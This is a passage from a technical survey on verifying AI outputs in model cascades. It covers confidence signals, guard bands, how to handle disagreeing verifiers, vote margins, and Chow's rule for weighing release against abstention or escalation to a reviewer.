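The simplest signal, a score's distance from a threshold, works well when the score is good. In the 4,850 judgments that Li and colleagues analysed, Jev was right on 55.1% of items when its confidence was below 0.6 and on 97.8% when its confidence was 1. Above 0.9, it was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra (94.7% and 94.4%), and below 0.9 it was 7 points less accurate. But the right threshold varied greatly between tasks. To stay within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, the cascade had to escalate nothing on RewardBench, 11% of items on HaluEval (a threshold of 0.8) and 90% on JudgeBench (a threshold of 0.99).

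If two candidates' probabilities sum to 1 and the higher one is w, the gap between them is 2w − 1. That is twice w's distance from 0.5, so the two measures carry the same information. With more candidates, the gap between the top two adds information that the top score alone doesn't give. For example, scores of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 are nearly tied at the top, while 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16 have a clear leader.

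Score gaps are harder to use when the scores are not probabilities, because a gap of a given size has no fixed meaning. Li and colleagues also tried a reward model, which scores each response separately, as the first judge. The cascade accepted the reward model's choice when the two scores differed by at least 4 and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra. It scored 2.84 points higher than GPT-6 Astra alone on RewardBench but 6.67 points lower on JudgeBench. A cascade using Jev's probabilities with a threshold of 0.9 scored 1.27 points higher than GPT-6 Astra alone on RewardBench and 0.74 points lower on JudgeBench.

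Agreement over repeated runs was the most informative signal that Ghosh and colleagues tested, but it took about ten times as much computation as the others. It can still be badly misleading. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants each drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often on the same questions, and 36% of its majority answers were wrong when it did. A model that repeats a mistake every time has perfect agreement, so more runs cannot reveal the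 mistake.

Those experiments repeated the answering, but an operator can also repeat the judging. Repeating an identical request gives no new information for some verifiers. In tests by Li and colleagues, Jev changed none of its decisions over 96 repeated requests. Rewording the instructions changed 4 of 48 decisions. Reversing the order of the two responses changed 95 of 1,850, but 92 of those already had a confidence below 0.9, so the reversal added little information beyond the confidence score. Reversing the order was more useful for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 52% of the changed decisions had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Averaging its probabilities over both orders raised the AUROC for finding its mistakes from 0.817 to 0.905. An operator can also use the margin of a vote among several different verifiers, though its value depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

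Checking an answer with token probabilities takes only one model call. Fanconi and van der Schaar, in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked a model whether an answer was correct and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". After calibration on about 100 labelled examples, this method gave the best balance of cost and accuracy among the verification methods they compared. Their calibration also estimates how uncertain each probability is, and the system hands the question to a person when that uncertainty is too large, even if the probability is high.

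Operators cannot always get token probabilities. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* reports that OpenAI's interface rejects requests for them when the model is GPT-6 Astra. Token probabilities are also not clearly better than the alternatives at predicting correctness. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found rank correlations with correctness of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for token probability, but the error ranges were too wide to show which was best.

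The evidence on stated confidence differs sharply between models. Ghosh and colleagues asked their small models to state it in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. Three measurements of the same thing should agree closely, but the rank correlations between them were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247. In the third format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that stated confidence was near chance on questions where simple classifiers using the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

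Larger models can do much better. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities ranked its own mistakes with an AUROC of 0.894 on RewardBench, 0.907 on JudgeBench and 0.831 on HaluEval, at least as well as Jev's probabilities ranked Jev's mistakes. But not every large model does this well. On JudgeBench, 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes had a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25% of GPT-6 Astra's.

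The last two signals can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes averaging the confidence values that the model's possible digits stand for, weighted by the probability of each digit. If the model gives a 60% probability to a digit that stands for 0.95 and 40% to one that stands for 0.65, the result is 0.83, compared with 0.95 from the written digit alone.

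Comparisons between these signals often conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the signal that looks best can change with the measurement method, even when the answers are the same. An operator therefore has to compare the signals on gold-labelled outputs from the intended task, using each signal's AUROC for detecting the verifier's own mistakes.

### Guard bands

Industrial inspectors have long had rules for results that lie too close to a limit. The standard guide is JCGM 106, *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012). Suppose a shaft may be at most 10.00 mm wide. If an inspector measures exactly 10.00 mm and the measurement is equally likely to be too high or too low, there is a 50% chance that the shaft is too wide. The inspector therefore sets a stricter limit for acceptance, and the distance between the two limits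 is called the guard band.

The width of the band is often set to twice the measurement's standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the values the shaft's true width might reasonably have. If the gauge has a standard uncertainty of 0.01 mm, the inspector passes only shafts that measure 9.98 mm or less. With normally distributed uncertainty, a shaft that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being too wide. A shaft measured at 9.99 mm does not pass, although it is probably good. A finer gauge with a standard uncertainty of 0.002 mm would raise the limit to 9.996 mm, so the inspector would pass more good shafts.

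A guard band can also protect against false rejection. In an example from OIML, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% where the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

A guard band on each side of the limit creates an escalation band. The inspector could pass shafts up to 9.98 mm, reject those of 10.02 mm or more, and measure the rest with the finer gauge. The guide includes a two-stage test for the steroid nandrolone in farm animals, with a limit of 2.00 µg/L. A laboratory whose measurements have a standard deviation of 0.20 µg/L adds 0.37 µg/L to the limit to be 95% sure that a sample exceeds it. Samples at 2.37 µg/L or more go on to a confirmation test. This guard band is only above the limit, so a sample at 2.20 µg/L gets no second test even though it is probably over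 the limit.

A calibrated score needs no guard band for its own noise. If 95% of outputs scored 0.95 are correct, that figure already includes the effect of noise in the scores. The operator still has to estimate calibration on new outputs and where to set the thresholds from a limited number of gold labels, so both remain uncertain. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, repeated fits on different parts of the 495 claims produced a threshold of 0.80 in 669 of 1,000 cases and the strictest available threshold in 253. The 0.80 threshold escalated 17.2% of claims, and the strictest escalated 64.8%.

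Li and colleagues dealt with this by adding a kind of guard band. They allowed the cascade to be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, and required the estimated difference to stay within that limit even after subtracting 1.645 standard errors. On 100 labelled pairs from a new task, a threshold of 0.90 lost exactly two points, which would have been acceptable without the guard band. Subtracting the guard band brought the loss to 4.3 points, so they used 0.95 instead. On 400 further pairs, the stricter threshold matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, while 0.90 would have lost only 0.25 points and escalated 58.5% of pairs instead of 67.8%. The guard band gained little in that case, but in their simulations with about 100 labels, it reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

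## What should happen when verifiers disagree?

Verifiers disagree for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. Suppose a patch passes the tests but a model judge rejects it. The judge's verdict may be so borderline that a second run would change it. The judge may be assessing readability, which the tests do not measure. The issue may be unclear about what the patch should do. Or the judge may have found a bug that the tests missed.

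| Cause | How to recognise it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The verdict changes when the same verifier runs again | Repeat the verifier and combine the results |
| Different properties | Each verdict is repeatable, but the verifiers apply different criteria | Require a pass on every property that matters |
| Ambiguous specification | Each verdict follows from a reasonable reading of the requirement | Settle the requirement, then check again |
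| Real error | One verifier gives evidence that someone else can reproduce | Reject the output |

### Random variation and the disagreement tolerance

Running a language model at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words, does not make its verdicts fully repeatable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at this setting. On average, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts between two identical runs. It changed on 43.4% of prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, but on only about 5% of those with the widest margins. The overall score moved by about one point because changes in favour of each model nearly cancelled out, so an operator who tracked only that score would miss the problem.

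The amount of noise depends on the judge. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. An operator therefore has to measure each verifier's noise separately by running it several times on the same outputs.

For verifiers that return scores, these measurements can set the disagreement tolerance, which is the largest gap between two scores that still counts as agreement. The scores must be on a common scale, so that 0.8 means the same thing from both verifiers. Suppose each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variations are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the difference is

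√(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07.

If the noise is normally distributed, two verifiers with the same average score for a patch will differ by more than twice this amount, 0.14, in only about 5% of cases. A smaller gap may be noise, so scores of 0.80 and 0.70 count as agreement, but scores of 0.80 and 0.55 do not.

Verifiers can disagree even when the gap between their scores is small. If their average scores for a patch differ by 0.10, a single run of each will give a gap below the 0.14 tolerance about 70% of the time. Averaging four runs of each verifier halves the noise and lowers the tolerance to 0.07, so the gap falls below the tolerance only about 20% of the time.

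In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, at the default temperature. The scores for a given answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. With two judges that noisy, scores would have to differ by more than about 1.7 points to count as a disagreement, so an 8 from one and a 9 from the other would not count as one.

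When two scores differ by less than the tolerance, it is reasonable to average them, but the average must still pass the acceptance threshold. In the earlier patch example, the cascade accepts scores above 0.95 when a reviewer is available. Scores of 0.97 and 0.90 are within the tolerance and average 0.935, so the cascade sends the patch to review. Averaging is riskier when the gap is too large to be noise. With no reviewer available, the threshold is 0.80, and scores of 0.99 and 0.65 average 0.82. The cascade would release the patch even though one verifier may have found a serious fault. It should abstain unless it can find out why the scores differ.

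For pass-or-fail verdicts, the operator can take the majority verdict from several runs. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time took about three runs, and 95% took eleven. For the roughly half of questions with the least stable verdicts, reaching 90% took 15 runs.

Running the same verifier more times cannot reveal a mistake it makes consistently, just as repeating an answer cannot. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models scoring essays gave precise scores, but each model's scores were biased in its own direction.

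Rerunning a judge helps show how much of its disagreement with another judge is noise rather than a systematic difference. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 38.3% of the outcomes changed. GPT-4.1 had changed about 19% of its own outcomes when rerun, so roughly half of the disagreement could be expected from a rerun alone.

Yorke also asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without any reasoning, using shorter instructions. This version was much more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing between runs, but it disagreed with the original version on 41.6% of prompts. Most of those changes were from a win or a loss to a tie, and only 4.0% of prompts switched winners. The two versions mainly disagreed about how large a difference had to be to count.

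### Different criteria and unclear requirements

Verifiers can disagree without contradicting each other when they check different things. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. A check that repeats the arithmetic can pass this answer while a check of the reporting periods fails it, and both verdicts are right. The answer has to pass both checks rather than win a vote between them, because correct arithmetic does not make up for the wrong year.

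Unclear requirements are harder to deal with. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact calculation but may be equivalent in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. A more capable verifier cannot settle the matter if the question does not indicate whether the answer should be exact. A manual analysis of 80 cases where the paper's verifier still disagreed with the benchmark's labels attributed 53 to ambiguity or faulty labels and 27 to verifier errors.

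*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 65 disagreements between a model-based verifier and human annotators. In 54 of them, one side had read a criterion more strictly than the other. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026. The report gave only "May 22", which the annotators accepted and the verifier rejected.

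Models also differ in how strictly they read requirements. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which had models judge the work of coding agents, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as mandatory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Whoever wrote the requirement should decide such cases, and the decision should go into the instructions so the same dispute does not recur.

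Splitting a vague criterion into questions with checkable answers should prevent some disagreements, because such questions leave less room for interpretation. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found that very different raters agreed closely on whether a model had produced the right number, but did not agree reliably on whether it had noticed something and then abandoned it.

### When the checkers cause the disagreement

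Even simple programs can disagree about outputs that are all correct. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference answer. Xin rewrote 4,990 answers in ways that preserve their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a line break. Every rewritten answer is correct by construction, so any rejection is a false rejection.

Two configurations of the Math-Verify library disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 equivalent pairs tested. The default configuration reads answers in LaTeX, and the other reads plain expressions. Running either one again would not resolve the disagreement, because it comes from fixed rules.

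Part of the problem is that a program can return "wrong" when it should return "no verdict". Xin classifies 8,313 of the pairs as outside the plain-expression configuration's stated scope, for example because they contain unreduced fractions. The configuration still rejected about 92% of them. Xin's figures imply that these pairs account for a little under half of the disagreements. A cascade should treat a rejection outside a verifier's scope as an abstention and send the answer to a verifier that can handle its form.

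Most of the remaining failures are even simpler to fix. Among answers that each configuration is supposed to handle, spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default configuration's failures and 74.1% of the other's. For example, both reject ½ if a full stop follows it. Removing stray punctuation before the comparison would take far less computation than using a stronger model to settle the disagreement.

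A third program in the audit returned no verdict on 12.7% of the pairs, usually because it could not parse them, but it accepted every pair it judged. It was much less reliable on wrong answers. Its numerical comparison allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more.

AutoVerifier first runs small programs that judge an answer only if it is in a form they can compare safely, and otherwise abstain. For example, if a question asks for torque in newton metres and the reference answer is 6.79 Nm, one rule accepts a bare "6.79" because the question specifies the unit. If the response contains several final numbers, the rule abstains. In tests on four benchmarks, these programs settled 32% of cases without contradicting any of the benchmarks' labels, and GPT-5.4 mini judged the rest. Average accuracy was 93.05%, compared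 with 91.29% when GPT-5.4 mini judged every case.

### Vote margins and the one-ballot result

With more than two verifiers, an operator can count votes. The vote margin is the difference between the number of votes on each side, or |2s − k| if s of k verifiers accept an output. In a panel of seven, a 4–3 vote has a margin of 1, a 5–2 vote a margin of 3, and a unanimous vote a margin of 7.

When a panel has an odd number of judges, replacing one judge's ballot with the result of another check, such as a test run, can change the majority only if the margin is one vote (Shu, 2026, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*).

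To prove this, we write k = 2j + 1, so the panel accepts an output when at least j + 1 judges do. Replacing one vote changes the number of accepting votes by at most 1, so the decision can change only if that number goes from j to j + 1 or from j + 1 to j. In both cases, the original margin |2s − k| is 1. Conversely, if the margin is 1, reversing any vote on the winning side changes the decision. The proof makes no assumption about the accuracy of the judges or of the new check.

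Panels with an even number of judges need a rule for ties. Suppose a panel of six rejects an output when the vote is 3–3. Changing one vote can turn that tie into an acceptance, or turn a 4–2 acceptance into a tie and therefore a rejection. Changing one vote can't reverse a 4–2 rejection, even though the margin is the same, because a tie still counts as a rejection.

Shu then measured how much a new ballot helps in practice. Seven judges voted on 3,241 code solutions written by seven other models for problems from the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks. The full test suites determined whether each solution was correct. The new ballot came from the first 20% of the tests for each problem.

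The panel split 4–3 in 525 cases (16.2%). In these cases, the test result replaced the vote of one judge in the majority, so it determined the verdict. This raised accuracy on these cases from 62.1% to 81.7%.

| Method | Share of cases using the tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 0% | 82.44% |
| Tests replace a random judge on 4–3 votes | 16.2% | 84.26% |
| Tests replace a majority judge on 4–3 votes | 16.2% | 85.62% |
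| Best single judge | 0% | 87.16% |
| Tests alone | 100% | 87.60% |

In one of the narrow votes, the panel rejected a correct formula for counting whole numbers that start or end with 1, and running the code overturned the verdict. One judge had made a mistake in its derivation, while three others had checked the formula and accepted it.

The experiment supports spending a limited number of extra checks on narrow votes, but it gives little reason to use a panel, which did worse than its best judge. Only 199 of the panel's 569 errors were in narrow votes. The other 370 were in wider votes, where changing one judge's ballot would not have changed the result. Shu's figures imply that the tests were also slightly more accurate than the panel on those wider votes, at 88.7% compared with 86.4%. The tests took 49 milliseconds per solution and each judge took 5.72 seconds, so an operator free to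 choose would run the tests first on every solution. Shu accepts that the method is useful only when something else, such as an audit rule, requires a panel.

The comparison also favours the tests because they were a subset of the tests that defined correctness. They could miss errors but could never reject a solution that the full suite accepted. An operator's tests may also reject correct solutions.

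### Which verifier may reject?

The simplest way to resolve a disagreement is to accept the stronger verifier's verdict, but whether a verifier should be able to reject an output depends on the evidence behind its verdict. A failing test is normally enough to reject an output, provided the test itself is correct. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working code.

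FinVerify, which checks numerical answers from financial agents, distinguishes explicitly between authoritative and heuristic checks. An authoritative check compares an answer with something like an official filing or a prescribed formula. A heuristic check might use a trained model to estimate whether a passage supports a claim. The system combines their results as follows:

- It accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes.
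- It rejects an answer if an authoritative check establishes a violation.
- It abstains if a heuristic check fails or the evidence for a required check is missing, provided no authoritative check has established a violation.

The system rejects a number that contradicts a company's filing, but abstains when it cannot find the number in the evidence. A pass on one check never cancels a failure on another.

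The results depended heavily on the quality of the evidence. Among 600 answers that it could compare with company filings, the system rejected 94 of the 96 wrong numerical answers, accepted one and abstained on one. It also rejected 17 correct answers, while a model judge without access to the full filings rejected 247.

On 357 longer analyses written by agents, 190 of them wrong, the trade-off was much less favourable:

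| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinVerify | 21 of 190 | 65 of 167 | 67 |
| Model judge | 120 of 190 | 12 of 167 | 1 |

FinVerify prevented most of the false acceptances, but it rejected 39% of the correct answers, even though its rules allow rejection only for an established violation. The rules are deterministic, but a language model prepares their inputs. If the model assigns the wrong period to a number, a later check may find a violation that does not exist. The system also treats a missing part of an answer as a violation. Guan, Chen and colleagues did not analyse the false rejections in detail, so the contribution of each cause is unknown. These figures may also overstate the system's accuracy, because its designers derived the categories of checks from the same 190 wrong answers.

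### When should a verifier overturn a vote?

A verifier should overturn a majority vote only if its evidence is stronger than the evidence from the votes. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a numerical rule. In the study, small models answered each mathematics problem four times. If the answers differed, a checker examined one solution for each distinct answer without seeing the vote counts.

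The strength of a favourable verdict is its likelihood ratio, Λ: the probability that the checker approves a correct answer divided by the probability that it approves a wrong one. Multiplying the odds that an answer is correct by Λ gives the new odds after the checker approves it. An answer with few votes should therefore replace the majority answer when

Λ > (odds for the majority answer) / (odds for the other answer).

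On a development set from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, answers with one, two and three votes were correct 9.7%, 51.1% and 77.8% of the time. The corresponding odds are about 0.11, 1.05 and 3.5. This gives three thresholds:

| Votes | Λ needed to overturn the leading answer |
|---|---|
| 3–1 | more than 32.4 |
| 2–1–1 | more than 9.7 |
| 2–2 | more than 1.0 |

When the small models checked their own answers, Λ was only 1.6, too low to justify overturning any majority. Letting them overturn majorities anyway corrected 18 answers but made 57 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had a Λ of 47.5 under the same procedure. It corrected 61 answers and made 2 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 88.5% to 93.5%.

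The checker did better when it could reason freely and pick an answer than when it had to fill in a form with quotations from the problem and a list of conditions. The difference was 0.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 3.7 and 9.2 points on two harder benchmarks, so the gain did not come from the form. Agrawal and colleagues did not test how well the larger model would have done by solving the problems itself. If it would have done better that way, there would be less reason to have it choose among the small models' answers.

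The thresholds are also a limited guide because they come from four samples of particular models on one benchmark, and the odds will differ elsewhere. On MATH-500, which is harder, the large model's Λ was 11.8, below the 27.9 threshold for overturning a 3–1 vote. The model still overturned five such votes, all correctly, but five cases are too few to show that the threshold was wrong. The method also never examines unanimous answers, which can be wrong.

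### Requiring agreement or abstaining

If no verifier is strong enough to decide, the cascade can release only the outputs that enough verifiers agree on. *VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on drawings of molecules from chemistry journals. Four programs convert each drawing into a machine-readable structure. The same molecule can have several valid text descriptions, so the system compares identifiers of the molecules instead, which keeps differences in notation from counting as disagreements.

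Taking the most common answer for every drawing helped little. On 263 drawings, the vote was right 74.5% of the time and the best single program 70.7%. On three other collections, the difference between the vote and the best program ranged from −0.6 to +1.6 percentage points. A vote can only choose among the answers the programs gave, so it cannot correct an error when all of them misread a drawing.

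Agreement became much more useful once the system could abstain:

| Rule | Drawings released | Released-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Release the most common answer | 100% | 25.5% |
| At least two of four agree | 81.7% | 11.2% |
| At least three of four agree | 52.1% | 1.5% |
| All four agree | 22.4% | 1.7% |

Requiring at least three matching answers removed nearly all the errors but withheld almost half of the drawings. Requiring unanimity withheld more than half of the remaining drawings without measurably reducing the error rate. One of the 59 unanimous answers was wrong, compared with two of the 137 answers with at least three matches, and these are too few errors to distinguish the two rates.

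Defining agreement too loosely creates the opposite problem. When Guan, Dong and colleagues let programs match on text if they could not produce an identifier, the system accepted 2,193 more structures from a large collection of articles. All of them were fragments or templates with unspecified parts rather than complete molecules.

The number of verifiers matters as well as the number that agree. Requiring three matching answers out of four is stricter than requiring three out of five. When the team added a fifth program but still required three matches, the share of drawings released rose from 52.5% to 67.3%, and the released-error rate rose from 2.2% to 4.5%. The increase in the error rate may be chance, but an operator who adds a verifier should still reconsider how many must agree.

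A drawing can also be escalated when the panel abstains. The team gave GPT-5.5 the 48 drawings on which no two programs agreed. It returned an answer for 27, of which 20 were right. This raised the share of drawings with a released answer from 81.7% to 92.0%, and the error rate among released answers from 11.2% to 12.8%. GPT-5.5 would have been a poor judge of the other drawings. Where exactly three programs agreed, it was right on 73.1% of drawings, compared with 98.7% for the programs' shared answer.

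## When is abstaining better than releasing?

Abstaining is better than releasing when the expected harm from a wrong output exceeds the expected benefit of a correct one plus the harm from withholding it. The classical treatment, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), grew out of work on machines that read business documents, which could refuse to name a smudged character instead of guessing.

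### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct release is worth U, a wrong one costs L, and an abstention costs d whether or not the output was correct. If the output is correct with probability p, releasing it is worth pU − (1 − p)L on average, and abstaining is worth −d. The cascade should therefore release the output when

p > (L − d)/(U + L).

With U = 1, L = 20 and d = 0.5, the threshold is 19.5/21, or about 0.93. An output with a 90% chance of being correct should be withheld, because releasing it loses 1.1 on average and withholding it loses 0.5. The calculation is the same whether the doubt comes from a low score or from disagreement between verifiers.

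Textbook versions usually set U = 0 and L = 1, so the threshold becomes 1 − d. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), abstaining has a loss of 0.2, so the classifier chooses a label only if that label's probability is above 0.8. With only two labels, abstaining is never better if its loss is at least half the loss from an error, because the likelier label is wrong at most half the time.

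The loss from an abstention is often the hardest of the three figures to estimate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses a method that does not need it, which is to release as many outputs as possible while keeping the released-error rate at or below a target. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) instead limits the share of abstentions, which suits an operator whose main constraint is how fast people can process withheld cases. Either method produces a threshold t that implies a loss per abstention of d = L − t(U + L). With the figures above, an operator who releases everything above 0.80 is acting as if each abstention loses 3.2, more than three times the gain from a correct release. If that loss seems too high, the operator needs a higher threshold.

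Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of withheld outputs changes with the threshold. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.94 to 0.93 releases another 2% of all outputs. About 6.5% of those will be wrong, which adds 0.13 percentage points to system risk. This works without gold labels, but only if the scores are calibrated.

Chow's rule also depends on calibration. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Using separate thresholds helped in tests on remote-sensing images.

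### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose the operator can also send an output to a reviewer who is always right and costs 0.3. The reviewer releases correct outputs and withholds wrong ones at the usual cost d. Writing c for the cost of the review, the average value of asking is

pU − (1 − p)d − c = 1.5p − 0.8.

| Probability correct | Release | Abstain | Ask the reviewer | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
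| 0.10 | −17.90 | −0.50 | −0.65 | Abstain |
| 0.50 | −9.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 | Ask |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.50 | 0.625 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.50 | 0.685 | Release |

Asking the reviewer is better than abstaining when p > c/(U + d), which is 0.3/1.5 = 0.20. Releasing is better than asking when p > 1 − c/(L − d), which is 1 − 0.3/19.5, or about 0.985. The cascade should therefore abstain without asking below the first threshold, ask between the two, and release above the second. This is the same escalation band as before, except that the cascade abstains instead of rejecting below it.

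The two thresholds respond to different costs:

| Change | Abstain below | Release above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.985 |
| A wrong release costs 5 instead of 20 | 0.20 | 0.933 |
| An abstention costs 2 instead of 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.983 |
| A review costs 1 instead of 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.949 |

Reducing the cost of a mistake lowers only the upper threshold, because a perfect reviewer never releases a wrong output. Increasing the cost of review also narrows the band, but it raises the lower threshold much more than it lowers the upper one. The thresholds meet at 0.93 when a review costs about 1.39. If review costs more than that, the cascade should skip it and follow Chow's rule.

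### Abstaining early

The region below 0.20 is a simple case of early abstention, in which an early tier withholds an item because later tiers would probably fail it too. If every tier checks the same output, a low probability that the output is correct is enough reason to abstain. If each tier writes a new answer, the small model's failure is a reason to abstain only if it predicts that the large model will fail too.

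Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, studied systems of the second kind. Each model has two thresholds. It returns its answer if its confidence is above the higher one, passes the question to the next model if its confidence is between the two, and abstains for the whole cascade if it is below the lower one. The last model either answers or abstains. The thresholds minimise

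P(wrong and released) + λ_c × expected cost + λ_a × P(abstention),

where the two weights set the price of computation and of abstaining relative to one error.

A worked example in the paper shows where the saving comes from. Suppose the large model would abstain on 30% of questions, and the small model can identify a fifth of these with 80% precision. The small model then abstains early on 7.5% of all questions, made up of 6% that the large model would also have abstained on and 1.5% that it would have answered. If an early abstention costs a tenth as much as a full run, the total cost falls by 6.75%, while the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

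The experiments compared early abstention with abstention by the last model only. They covered 16 pairs of models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o families and six benchmarks, including school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedMCQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and news summaries (XSum). The team fitted the thresholds on about 300 examples per benchmark, tested them on about 1,000, and averaged the results over many combinations of the two weights.

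| Benchmark | Combined loss | Cost | Errors | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −1.2% | −4.1% | −6.8% | +3.7 points |
| MedMCQA | −1.9% | −11.1% | −1.6% | +2.2 points |
| MMLU | −3.2% | −15.2% | −3.2% | +3.0 points |
| TriviaQA | +2.0% | −7.5% | −1.4% | +2.0 points |
| TruthfulQA | −1.7% | −19.7% | −2.4% | +2.5 points |
| XSum | −7.3% | −20.3% | −14.6% | +11.0 points |
| Average | −2.2% | −13.0% | −5.0% | +4.1 points |

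The clearest benefit of early abstention is that it saves computation, while the fall in errors is harder to attribute to it. If the error rate counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, as the loss does, withholding another 4.1% of questions at random would have lowered it by at least 4.1%. Much of the improvement also comes from XSum, without which the combined loss falls by only 1.2% on average.

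The gains from early abstention were largest when computation was penalized heavily and abstaining lightly, and they varied widely between pairs of models. Early abstention reduced the loss by 24% for a cascade from the smallest Llama model to the largest on XSum, but increased it by 17% for a cascade from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o on TriviaQA. With ideal thresholds, early abstention should never do worse, because setting the small model's abstention threshold to zero switches it off. The increases must come from imperfectly fitted thresholds, so an operator with only a few hundred labels should check on separate data that the extra threshold helps.

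### Deferring to a model or to a person

Zellinger and colleagues use one confidence score for both decisions. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, use two signals, the estimated probability of a correct answer and the standard deviation of that estimate. If the standard deviation is too high, the system sends the question to a person. Otherwise, it uses the probability to decide whether to return the small model's answer or ask the large model for a new one. If the large model's answer fails its own uncertainty test, the question also goes to a person. The paper calls this hand-over an abstention, but in the sense used here it is an escalation.

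Escalating to a larger model and abstaining are separate decisions because a small model's answer can be clearly wrong on a question that isn't hard for a larger model. The system should therefore escalate when the answer has a low probability of being correct, and refer the question to a person when that probability estimate is unreliable.

This goes beyond Chow's rule, which uses only the probability. The probability and the standard deviation also come from the same raw score, so the standard deviation mostly reflects how precisely the calibration sample lets us estimate the probability at that score. It can still help guard against poor calibration. Using it may also send people the questions whose answers would be most informative for the system, which updates its thresholds from those answers.

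In the main test, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the loss counted an abstention as a tenth of an error. The cascade had a lower total loss than either model alone with its own abstention threshold on two sets of school science questions and on MedMCQA. It showed no clear gain on MedQA, a set of US medical board questions.

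The medical results were weak even before any person was involved. On science questions, having the large model check the small one's answers gained more accuracy per unit of extra cost than switching to the large model, by 118% on the easier set and 38% on the harder one. On the two medical sets, the differences were 6% and −4%, both smaller than their standard errors. In a later version of the paper, which adds MMLU, Fanconi and van der Schaar also report that the cascade beat single models in most cases. They warn that some price settings make the system use one model for everything, and that sparse or mistaken human feedback may slow its learning.

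### What abstaining costs

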